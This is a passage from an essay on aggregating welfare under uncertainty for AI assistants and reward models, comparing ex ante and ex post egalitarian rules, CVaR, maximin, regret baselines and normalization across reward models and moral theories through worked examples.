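Under both P and Q, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of 10 or 0, so each has an expected utility of 5. A designer who maximizes the lowest expected utility therefore ranks P and Q equal, and both above R. This rule is *ex ante*, meaning that it evaluates each person's prospects before the uncertainty resolves and then compares the people.

An *ex post* rule evaluates the distribution of utilities under each hypothesis, then combines those evaluations across hypotheses. P leaves somebody with 0 under both hypotheses. Under Q, the worst-off person has 10 or 0, which averages 5 across hypotheses, so a designer who cares about the expected utility of whoever is worst off prefers Q. If she instead averages over people and plans for the worst hypothesis, she prefers P, because it guarantees an average of 5 per person.

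The order in which we aggregate over people and hypotheses makes no difference if we average over both or take the minimum over both. With most other combinations, it can change the result.

### One tail fraction or two

A designer can avoid choosing an order by putting all the cells into one list and applying a single CVaR, but this cannot distinguish P from Q. Both become a list of two tens and two zeros, each with a weight of one quarter, so any rule that uses only the values and their weights must treat them the same. Yet P is certain to disappoint one person, while Q treats the two alike whatever happens. A single CVaR ranks R first when q is below 5/6, and P and Q joint first when q is above it.

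The expected value of a prioritarian sum has the same limitation. Averaging a sum over people across hypotheses gives a weighted sum over person-hypothesis cells, so the formula pools the cells even though it looks like an ex post rule.

Using two tail fractions solves this. Suppose the designer takes CVaR over people under each hypothesis, with tail fraction q<sub>people</sub>, and then takes CVaR of the results over hypotheses, with tail fraction q<sub>hyp</sub>. If both fractions are at least one half, the scores are

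P: 10 − 5/q<sub>people</sub>

Q: 10 − 5/q<sub>hyp</sub>

Lowering q<sub>people</sub> gives more priority to the worst off and favours Q, while lowering q<sub>hyp</sub> adds caution about error and favours P, so caution cannot substitute for fairness here. If the designer reverses the order and takes CVaR for each person first, P and Q tie for any choice of fractions, because each person faces the same gamble under both.

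### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Anyone who prefers Q to P has to reject a premise of the *aggregation theorem*, which Harsanyi published in 1955. Unlike his impartial observer theorem, it does not use a veil of ignorance. Mongin and Pivato set out three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility.
2. The preferences of a social observer, who ranks policies for the whole group, satisfy the same axioms.
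3. The observer follows the *Pareto principle*. If everybody is indifferent between two options, so is she. If somebody prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, she prefers it too.

Her ranking must then follow a weighted sum

W = a<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub> + b

with positive weights, which need not be equal.

The dinner example shows why these premises leave no room for aversion to inequality. Ann and Ben are each indifferent between P and a sure utility of 5, so by the Pareto principle the observer is indifferent between P and 5 for both of them. Let s(x, y) be her utility when Ann gets x and Ben gets y. Because she maximizes expected utility,

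½ s(10, 0) + ½ s(0, 10) = s(5, 5)

If she is impartial, s(10, 0) equals s(0, 10), so both equal s(5, 5). She must therefore think that 10 for one person and 0 for the other is exactly as good as 5 each.

Amartya Sen objected to calling this result utilitarian. The utilities in the theorem represent preferences between gambles, and other numbers, such as their cubes, would represent the same preferences equally well. Adding up the utilities gives total welfare only if they also measure welfare, which requires a further argument.

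The theorem also requires everybody to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato give an example of a gamble with two possible states, in each of which one person gains 20 and the other loses 10. Each person gives a probability of 0.6 to the state in which they gain, so each expects 8 and both favour the gamble over getting nothing. They agree only because each expects to win, and Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. In 1995 he proved that, apart from special cases, no observer can satisfy all the premises if people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. An assistant can avoid the contradiction by using its own credences for everybody, but the expected utilities it calculates may then differ from the ones Ann and Ben would calculate for themselves.

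### Diamond and fair chances

Suppose the assistant could also book a steakhouse, S, which Ann loves (utility 10) and Ben hates (utility 0) under both hypotheses. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum ranks P and S equally, because total utility is 10 in every case. Diamond's objection about coin tosses applies here too. P seems better because it gives both people a fair chance.

Harsanyi replied that an observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality, including expected utility. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example is a test of those standards. Harsanyi also argued that a "great lottery of life" has already given everyone a chance at each position, so another lottery adds nothing. One response is to distinguish accidents of birth from life chances, because an observer may reasonably treat the two lotteries differently.

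Ex ante rules agree with Diamond. The lowest expected utility is 5 under P and 0 under S. But preferring P violates both expected utility theory and *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option at least as good under every hypothesis is at least as good overall. If it doesn't matter which person gets 10 and which gets 0, S is as good as P under each hypothesis, so by dominance it is as good overall.

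Comparing P and R shows why this is a problem in practice. An assistant that maximizes the lowest expected utility books the Thai restaurant, which scores 5, over pizza, which scores 4. If it then asks Ann whether she likes Thai food, it learns from either answer that somebody will get 0 at the Thai restaurant, so the same rule now favours pizza. The assistant knew before booking that either answer would have this effect. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a larger example, in which climate change will benefit either high or low latitudes at the expense of the other. Both outcomes are much worse overall than no climate change, but if nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

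Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal argue that an ex ante egalitarian can avoid such reversals by letting decisions depend on the past. After a fair coin toss, for example, there is no need to toss again. Similarly, the assistant could keep the Thai booking after Ann's answer, because she and Ben had equal chances when it made the booking. The assistant would then be consistent, but it would have to take one of them to a restaurant they hate even though it could still change the booking.

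### Fleurbaey's equally distributed equivalent

The usual ex post alternative, the expected value of a prioritarian sum, satisfies dominance but can override a preference that everyone shares. With square roots, the average over the four cells is about 1.6 for Q and 2 for R, so R ranks higher. But Q gives both Ann and Ben higher expected utility, and since it never makes them unequal, inequality can't explain why it ranks lower.

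Fleurbaey's solution is to convert the distribution under each hypothesis into its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everybody had it, and then average these levels over the hypotheses:

E[ φ<sup>−1</sup>( (φ(u<sub>1</sub>) + … + φ(u<sub>n</sub>)) / n ) ]

With square roots for φ, the equivalent of 10 and 0 is 2.5. P therefore scores 2.5, Q scores 5 and R scores 4.

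He derives this approach from three conditions. The rule must satisfy dominance, it must prefer a policy that makes everybody better off when there is no risk, and it must rank policies by expected utility when everybody always has the same utility. The main step of the proof is to replace the distribution of utilities under each hypothesis with its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, the policy is as good as before. Everybody now has the same utility under each hypothesis, so the last condition requires ranking policies by the expected value of that utility.

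The next table compares the main approaches, using square roots for the three egalitarian ones and converting all the scores into equivalents.

| Approach | P | Q | R | S | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum with equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | aversion to inequality in utility |
| concave function of each person's expected utility (ex ante) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | statewise dominance |
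| expected sum of a concave function (ex post) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | shared preferences about risk, even without inequality |
| Fleurbaey's expected equivalent (ex post) | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | shared preferences about risk when outcomes are unequal |

Fleurbaey's approach ranks P and S equal, so it does not answer Diamond's objection. He sets it aside by assuming that the utilities already include anything that matters about how an outcome came about. If having had a fair chance is good for Ben, his utility of 0 under P should be higher.

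Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed combining ex ante and ex post evaluations. For example, an equal mixture of the lowest expected utility and the expected utility of whoever is worst off gives 2.5 to P, 5 to Q, 4 to R and 0 to S. This ranking respects fair chances and puts Q above P. Fleurbaey objects that mixtures can have the defects of both approaches. If the weight on the ex ante part is above 0.8, P again ranks above R, although R is better for the worst-off person under both hypotheses.

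The two pure approaches also overlap little. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) compares Fleurbaey's family of rules with one based on functions of each person's expected utility. With three or more people and some mild conditions on preferences, only utilitarian rules belong to both.

### Who is uncertain

The most obvious objection to Fleurbaey is that his rule chooses R even though P gives both Ann and Ben a higher expected utility. He replies that we already know that under P one person will get 10 and the other 0, but not which person will get which. If Ann and Ben knew, one of them would prefer R. They agree on P only because they don't know who will get the 10, and he thinks informed preferences should take precedence.

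This reply is especially convincing for reward hypotheses. Ann and Ben presumably know whether they like Thai food, and only the assistant is uncertain. Neither of them sees the Thai restaurant as an even gamble, and one of them already objects to it, so there is no actual agreement for the assistant to override. Ben also has an even chance only on the assistant's evidence, so P is less fair to him than a coin toss would be, although the assistant isn't favouring Ann.

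The ex ante view is more plausible when the people share the uncertainty, for instance because nobody knows whether a treatment will work. It also fits an example in *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026), in which a traveller asks a chatbot to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city and doesn't yet know what kind of visitor she is.

Fleurbaey takes more seriously the objection that people unaffected by a choice can change how the formula ranks the options. Suppose Ann can have a sure 5 or an even chance of 11 or 0, and the choice does not affect Ben. She prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5.5. If Ben has 5, Fleurbaey's formula with square roots gives 5 for the sure option and about 4.5 for the gamble, so it ranks the sure option higher. If Ben has 0, the scores are 1.25 and about 1.4, so it ranks the gamble higher. CVaR also fails separability in this way.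 Fleurbaey points out that in real life only the dead face no risk at all, so the well-being of past generations could affect which risks the living should take.

He proves that this problem has no easy solution. Given dominance, if the rule must respect a risk that part of the population takes together while everyone else is unaffected, it must again be a weighted utilitarian sum. His main defence is that the comparison with past generations may be reasonable, since we do worry about leaving our descendants worse off than our ancestors, and principles of sustainability reflect that worry.

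Rank-weighted welfare conflicts less with people's own preferences. Applying it ex post means ranking people under each hypothesis, weighting their utilities by rank, and averaging across hypotheses. This respects everyone's expected utility as long as the order from worst off to best off is the same under every hypothesis. P breaks this condition because Ann and Ben swap places. The standard Gini weights for two people, ¾ and ¼, give P, Q and R the same scores as the square roots did.

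### Losses that come together

Fleurbaey's approach depends on whether people's losses coincide, which expected utilities alone do not show. If Ann and Ben each had an independent even chance of 10 or 0, the score with square roots would be 3.75, between P's 2.5 and Q's 5. He applies the same reasoning to a hazard that gives each of two people a one-half chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is always one, but under his rule the hazard is worst if it is certain to kill exactly one of them, and least bad if they live or die together.

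Someone whose priority is avoiding disasters that affect everyone at once would reverse this order, as does the rule that maximizes average utility under the worst hypothesis. Fleurbaey suspects that this attitude comes from a worry that a catastrophe would prevent future generations from existing, and the population he considers already includes them. The disagreement matters for any assistant with a single reward model, because one error in that model can affect all users at once.

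Not knowing people's attitudes to risk creates a further difficulty for the designer. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) shows that three reasonable principles are inconsistent: statewise dominance, respect for each person's preferences about risk, and ignoring attitudes to risk when comparing riskless outcomes. If changing somebody's attitude to risk doesn't affect how good any final outcome is, then by dominance it can't affect how good a gamble is either.

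In their example, a cautious person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, which she values as much as a sure 22,500. A risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000, which he values as much as a sure 23,000. He is better off if we compare the sure amounts, but she will have more money than him in either state. So an assistant that respects each user's attitude to risk may also have to consider those attitudes when it compares how well off the users are afterwards.

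### Expected welfare in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have the same dispute about separate runs of a policy. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) maximize *expected welfare*. They apply a welfare function to people's total rewards in each run, then average the results over runs. The alternative, the *welfare of expected returns*, averages each person's total reward over runs before applying the welfare function. When the welfare function is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns.

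Fan and colleagues give an example that resembles the choice between P and R. One policy picks one of two users at random, with equal probability, and gives that user a reward of 1 and the other 0. Another policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The welfare function is the geometric mean. The random policy ranks higher by the welfare of expected returns, which is 0.5, but its expected welfare is 0 because one user gets nothing in every run. They choose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is fair only on average across runs.

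Maximizing expected welfare is computationally harder than maximizing the welfare of expected returns, which is tractable because expected returns are linear in the state-action occupancies that BROIL also uses. Suppose a policy hands out indivisible items one at a time, and each action gives the next item to one of the users. Finding the policy with the highest geometric mean of the users' returns is then a known hard problem in fair division, and researchers believe no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case. Expected welfare can also require the policy to remember what each person has received. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household and should consider whose favourite it bought last week.

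*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that designers should maximize the welfare of expected returns, because the welfare function is nonlinear and so maximizing expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. But nonlinearity explains only why the two objectives differ. It doesn't show which one is fair.

Their own method also uses expected welfare. It leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities with scores from a second network, which tracks each person's reward so far. In training, each step's reward is the resulting increase in Gini welfare. These increases add up over a run to the welfare of the final totals, and averaging over runs gives expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues treat expected welfare as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but the two can differ when people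 change rank between runs. To evaluate a policy, they average each person's rewards over 100 runs and then apply the welfare function. With weights of ¾ on the worse-off person and ¼ on the better-off, a policy that gave two people 10 and 0 in half the runs and 0 and 10 in the others would score 2.5 in training and 5 in evaluation.

One test environment simulates the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat. A policy that wiped out the otters in half the runs and the abalone in the other half could look balanced when averaged across runs, even though it would lose a species in every run.

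Averaging over runs makes more sense if the same people take part in many runs and their gains and losses can offset each other. If Ann and Ben ate out every week and the assistant alternated between their favourite restaurants, both could do well over a year. A designer can include this in expected welfare by treating the year as one run. The correct reward hypothesis, however, stays the same every week. If it is hypothesis 1, an assistant that keeps booking the Thai restaurant gives Ben 0 every time.

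The choice of objective also determines whether randomizing can make a policy fairer. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the Gini welfare of expected returns and find that randomized policies can improve on deterministic ones. If one policy gives two stakeholders returns of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10, choosing between the policies with a fair coin raises the Gini welfare of expected returns from 2.5 to 5. This matches Diamond's preference for a fair lottery. Expected Gini welfare stays at 2.5, because welfare is 2.5 whichever policy the coin selects.

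Park and colleagues use expected welfare for a language-model assistant that is given the distribution of preferences across its users but not the current user's preferences. They prove that the assistant never needs to randomize, because the welfare of a random response is an average over the possible responses, and the best of those is at least as good as the average. When there are two groups of users, a purely utilitarian assistant caters entirely to the group the current user probably belongs to. With enough aversion to inequality, it may instead combine features that suit each group, much as the cautious assistant chooses pizza.

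A system can also ask users questions, though each question burdens them. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating a question as 0.3 times as bad for the user as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for a utilitarian, nine with strong aversion to inequality, and all ten with even stronger aversion. In their theoretical model, where a question is as bad as a wrong guess, the best number can rise and then fall back to zero as aversion increases, because the questions themselves leave every user worse off.

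## Weights, scales, baselines and groups

Policy A gives nine people 10 each and the tenth person 0, B gives the nine 7 each and the tenth 4, and C gives everybody 5, so maximin picks C. This result takes the units, zero points, groups and weights behind the numbers as given. A critic might say that describing a tail objective with an attractive phrase such as "protecting the worst off" hides these choices. We can test this objection by changing the choices one at a time. Each cell below gives a policy's lowest number after one change.

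| Change | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| triple person 10's numbers | 0 | 7 | 5 | B |
| add 8 to person 10's numbers | 8 | 7 | 5 | A |
| subtract the best utility each person could have had | −5 | −3 | −5 | B |
| average people within two groups of five | 8 | 6.4 | 5 | A |

### Units and zeros

Tripling person 10's numbers turns her 0, 4 and 5 into 0, 12 and 15. Her life and preferences are unchanged, but she no longer has the lowest number under B, so B's minimum rises to 7. Any factor above 1.25 switches the maximin choice from C to B.

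The mean also depends on units, though it is less sensitive to them here. The option with the highest mean changes from A to B when the factor exceeds 6.75, and to C when it exceeds 18. Larger numbers give person 10 more influence over the mean, but they also make her look better off, so maximin protects her less.

Adding a constant to one person's numbers raises every policy's mean equally, so it doesn't change their ranking by mean. But it can make maximin choose any of the three policies. For example, adding 8 to person 10's column makes maximin choose A, because the person who gets nothing now appears to have 8. The mean therefore needs only comparable *units* (one more unit for Ann is as good as one more for Ben), while maximin needs comparable *levels* (we can tell whether Ann is worse off than Ben), and CVaR needs both units and levels to be comparable.

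Reward hypotheses raise the same problem. In Alice's case, the target is worth 1 whether or not she minds lava, which puts the two hypotheses on one scale. Reward models trained on different people's comparisons may have no such shared value. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that if one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, max-min training will largely follow that model. The group it represents could then dominate because of an arbitrary zero point.

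Their remedy subtracts a constant from each model's scores for a given prompt. The constant is

β · log E[e<sup>r/β</sup>]

where r is the reward, E averages over the starting model's responses, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from that model. This is also the highest value that any policy could achieve on reward minus penalty. So the method measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible result for each reward model, and then minimizes the largest shortfall. It resets the zeros but leaves differences in units, and it commits the designer to a particular baseline.

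### Regret and other baselines

A person's *regret* under a policy is how much better off they would have been under the available policy that is best for them. For each of the first nine people, the regrets are 0 under A, 3 under B and 5 under C. For person 10, they are 5, 1 and 0. The largest regret is 3 under B and 5 under A and C, so *minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest regret, picks B.

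The change of baseline also affects CVaR. At q = 0.2, the average of the worst fifth of regrets is 2.5 for A and 3 for B, so A wins on regrets, whereas B wins on utilities. On regrets, A wins whenever q is above one sixth, B wins below that, and C never wins.

Regret is a better measure for reward hypotheses than for people. If every available policy does badly under some hypothesis, that hypothesis gives the designer little reason to prefer one policy to another, and its regrets are rightly small. For this reason, BROIL's regret objective ignored the possibility that every step was penalized. But a person who would get 1 under the best policy and 0 under the worst can never have a regret above 1, so minimax regret gives her interests little protection precisely because no available policy would help her much.

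Regrets also depend on which policies are available. Suppose the designer adds a policy D, which reverses A by giving person 10 a utility of 10 and everyone else 0. The largest regrets become 10 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 10 for D, so the choice moves from B to C even though nobody would select D.

Another possible baseline is what people would have if no agreement were reached. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of everyone's gains over this fallback. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result. In the table, if everyone's fallback is 0, A's product is 0 and B ranks first. If person 10's fallback is −1 instead, her gain under A is 1. The product is then one billion for A and about 200 million for B, so A ranks first and she gets 4 units less than she would under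 B.

### Groups and weights

Developers often have too little data to estimate a separate utility function for every person, so they use group averages. If person 10 is in a group of five, the group's average is 8 under A, 6.4 under B and 5 under C. The other group averages 10, 7 and 5, so maximin over groups picks A, even though person 10 gets nothing under A, because the other four members keep their group's average high.

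Maximin picks B with five pairs and A when person 10 is in a group of three or more, which matches the thresholds for q. Averaging her with one other person has the same effect here as CVaR at q = 0.2, and averaging her with four others has the same effect as q = 0.5. A designer who claims to use maximin but applies it to large groups may therefore have chosen a fairly high tail fraction without noticing.

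Choosing the weights is another decision. Evidence about what people want can lower the credence in a hypothesis, but it can't lower person 10's share of the population. Maximin ignores both kinds of weight, as long as none is zero. For CVaR, a column's weight determines how much of the tail that column can fill.

A designer might instead give every group equal weight, so that a minority counts as much as the majority. If person 10 forms one group and the other nine form another, each group has a weight of one half. The mean then picks B instead of A, and CVaR picks C for any q below 0.75. But the result depends on how the designer divides people into groups. Splitting the nine into three groups of three reduces person 10's weight to a quarter, and the mean picks A again.

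Weighting by need gives person 10 more weight than her population share because she has a stronger claim to help. If she counts three times, the mean ranks the options as if her welfare numbers were multiplied by three. With CVaR at q = 0.2, she now fills the whole tail under A and B, so the choice moves from B to C, whereas multiplying her welfare numbers by three would have left B first. A designer who weights by need and then averages the tail also gives priority twice, in the weights and in the rule.

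The tail fraction, q, is the most visible of these choices. Few people will have firm views about whether to average the worst fifth or the worst quarter, but in the original table averaging the worst fifth selects B and averaging the worst quarter selects A. The choice of q also determines whose gains count, since CVaR weights everyone in the tail equally and ignores gains above it.

Chen and Hooker make a similar complaint about other formulas. A designer who mixes total utility with the minimum can't easily justify a mixing weight of 0.3 rather than 0.5. The exponent in Atkinson-type rules at least gives an exchange rate between people. With the sum of logarithms, one unit for a person at 2 is worth about four units for a person at 8, but nothing outside the formula indicates which exchange rate is right.

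Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter measured in utility, Δ, which John Hooker and H. Paul Williams introduced in 2012. Their rule gives priority to anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest. A health planner could discuss Δ in years of life, for example. The original rule ignored how well disadvantaged people above the minimum were doing, so Chen and Hooker replaced its maximin component with leximin. The parameter Δ is easier to interpret than q, but it depends on the units and levels that the first two changes to the table put in doubt.

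### Moral theories on a common scale

Philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. They can assign credences to the theories and maximize expected value, but only if the theories' values are on one scale. Under *utilitarianism*, an action's value depends on how much well-being it produces, while under a *deontological* theory it depends largely on whether the action follows moral rules. Neither theory includes a way to convert its values into the other's.

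*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) studies this problem with simulated agents. In its simplest example, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Under the utilitarian theory, doing nothing scores −X and diverting scores −1. The deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, so doing nothing scores 0 and diverting scores −1.

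With five people on the track, an agent that maximizes the credence-weighted sum diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten raises this threshold to about 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that the change should make no difference, because the deontological theory still ranks every action and gamble as before.

They therefore turn to voting. Under their principle of *proportional say*, a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. They treat credence as the share of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. The veil of ignorance treats a population as a gamble, and this approach does the reverse.

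Their first method, *Nash voting*, trains a separate agent to vote on behalf of each theory. Every agent gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the system scales the votes by credence. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both agents used all their votes. When the agents faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the second one's stakes, they sometimes saved votes, so the stakes had some effect.

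Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another example, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is a reasonable compromise if X is large and the credences are similar, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Choosing a theory at random has the same flaw. It also has a more dangerous one, because if the system draws a new theory at every step, it will eventually act on a theory with a credence of only 0.1%, including when that theory favours a disaster.

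The second method, *variance voting*, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores. It subtracts the theory's average score over the available actions, divides by the typical spread of its scores, and weights the result by credence. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten therefore no longer changes its votes. Variance voting produces a compromise in the example above, and its choice also depends on the number of people on the track.

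But it can react to options that no theory favours. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory ever favours, scoring −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Adding it made the agent more likely to leave the trolley alone. In a simplified version with ten people on the track, where we normalize over only the options in that one decision, the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the doomsday action, or above about 77% with it. The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes small after normalization.

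This is the same kind of failure as minimax regret's reaction to policy D, and it may be unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved that any deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly reports that no normalization method can respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and ignore irrelevant options at once.

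Ecoffet and Lehman also show how grouping can affect votes between theories. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6, and each theory can cast votes equal to the square root of its credence. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If a philosopher then splits deontology into two versions that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, together they cast 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

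### Normalization and its costs

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat comparisons between people and between moral theories as the same formal problem. They compare ways of putting scores on a common scale by using the *principle of equal say*, which requires theories with equal credence to have equal influence.

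| What the method makes equal | Who raised it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| best score minus worst | Lockhart | favours theories that put nearly every option in one of two classes |
| best minus average | Sepielli | favours theories with a few terrible options |
| average minus worst | Sen | favours theories with a few excellent options |
| variance | MacAskill and colleagues | an irrelevant option can change the choice |
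| average distance from the median | MacAskill and colleagues | only one of their two main arguments supports it |
| average difference between pairs of options | MacAskill and colleagues | reflects how often a theory gets its way, but not how much that matters |

Their objection to the first method uses the example of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Equalizing the ranges makes this lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if her credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

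Both of their main arguments, in the form they consider most natural, lead to giving theories equal variance. In the first, they measure a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that gives every option the same score, because such a theory has no influence on the decision. Ordinary geometric distance gives the standard deviation, and other measures of distance give the range or the average distance from the median. In the second, they measure how much a small increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standards. Making this improvement equal for all theories again leads to equal variances.

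Normalizing also requires choosing which options to include. *Narrow* methods normalize separately within each decision. This makes them easy to apply, but they can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also treat every decision as equally important under every theory, though a small lie may matter greatly to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. *Broad* methods avoid both problems by normalizing across all the decisions an agent might face, but nobody can list those decisions in practice.

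*DARC* (2026) describes a method for choosing among a language model's candidate responses. The method uses narrow normalization when it combines several reward models. For each prompt, it subtracts each model's average score over the candidates and divides by the standard deviation. This removes arbitrary units and zeros. But if a group hardly cares which answer it gets, dividing by a very small standard deviation can make its preferences look as strong as anyone else's.

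Methods that avoid comparing theories may also do worse by every theory's standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who will soon receive evidence that favours one of them. She must then choose between an option worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If she follows the theory she then finds more credible, she picks the first option. If the evidence will raise that theory's credence from 0.5 to 0.6, this plan has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory before the evidence arrives, while always taking the second option has a value of 4 on each.

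Gustafsson argues that this problem extends to variance normalization. Narrow normalization has the problem because, with only two options, it makes the gap between them the same for both theories, so the choice always follows the more credible theory. Normalizing over both possible decisions together avoids the mistake in this example.

Another approach is to look for something the theories agree on. Carr surveys several such proposals in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Jacob Ross, for instance, finds two outcomes that the theories don't disagree about and uses the difference between them as a shared unit. But the choice of unit can determine the answer. Suppose it is equally likely that an animal's welfare counts as much as a person's or only a hundredth as much. In units of human welfare, the animal's expected weight is about 0.5. In units of animal welfare, a person's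 expected weight is 50.5, which makes the animal's weight relative to the person's about 0.02. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* warns more generally that expected values can differ radically depending on which unit we hold fixed.

Carr also discusses theories that rank options without measuring the gaps between them. Such a theory might rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But it couldn't represent the gap between donating and bombing as much larger than the gap between the two donations. Carr doubts that it could ever be rational to give such a theory any credence. If a theory provided only a ranking, we could not average its values with those of other theories.

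A moral theory, like a reward hypothesis, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this as an objection to giving theories equal say. They disagree with each other about whether equal say reflects how theories really compare, but they think it can still prevent a theory that has a tiny credence and assigns enormous values to outcomes from determining every decision.

For welfare functions that give priority to the worst off, I think normalization works less well for stakeholders than for hypotheses, because normalizing variance and setting everyone's average to zero removes the information those functions depend on.

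Normalization makes someone who has 1, 2 or 3 under three policies indistinguishable from someone who has 101, 102 or 103, so "worst off" now means furthest below one's own average. In the table, the lowest normalized scores are −1.39 for A, −0.16 for B and −1.14 for C. Maximin therefore picks B, but it no longer protects the person with the least.

### Whether the mean hides less

Defenders of tail objectives can reply that every rule needs choices like these. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that standard RLHF already aggregates conflicting judgments. Williamson and Menon make the same point about classifiers, whose ordinary training objective is already an average of the subgroups' losses weighted by population share. A fairness objective only replaces this way of combining the losses with another. An engineer who has never considered groups has still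 chosen weights and units, and has in effect set q to 1. With CVaR, the choice of q is at least an explicit number that other people can dispute.

This is a good argument that the mean isn't neutral, but a tail objective still depends on more choices than the mean does. Changing someone's zero or measuring regret instead of utility never alters the ranking by the mean, and neither does grouping if each group's weight matches its size. Any of these changes can alter the ranking by a tail objective. So a designer who moves from the mean to CVaR makes one choice explicit but takes on others that the mean did not require. Publishing q without the baseline and the list of groups leaves out much of what determines the result.

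Halpern and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a well-chosen reward model need not inherit the model's desirable properties. A developer who wants to show that a system treats people fairly therefore has to examine both the formula and the policy's effects on people.

### Setting the degree of priority openly

One way to choose q is to learn it from people's judgments. Anyone who accepts CVaR and prefers B to both A and C in the table must want a q between 0.15 and about 0.233. The five-to-one priority that Nord's subjects gave the worst off corresponds to q = 0.28, just above this range. More comparisons would narrow the range or show that no value of q fits the person's answers.

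*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a related approach to learn how people weigh the outcomes of transplant policies. It represents a person's values as a list of non-negative weights. Doubling every weight leaves the person's preferences unchanged, so the method fixes the scale by making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The two conventions are equivalent for one person, but they can give different answers when a designer averages several people's weights. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two outcomes and another cares about both equally. The average puts three times as much weight on the first outcome as on the second under one convention, and about 2.4 times as much under the other. A designer who learns people's views on inequality therefore still has to decide how to combine them.

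A second proposal lets priority for the worst off depend on how well society is doing overall. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from medical triage. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis many switch to saving as many lives as possible. A simple rule that switches at a threshold can contradict itself. Suppose overall welfare below 0.4 counts as a crisis. One patient has a 20% chance of survival, another has 60%, and the only ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. Giving it to the stronger patient raises the average chance to 0.55, so there is no crisis and the planner should have used maximin. Maximin gives it to the weaker patient and measures welfare by the lowest chance, which is then 0.3, so there is a crisis.

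Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the mean and the minimum with a weight of v on the minimum:

v = (1 − v) · mean + v · minimum

which gives

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

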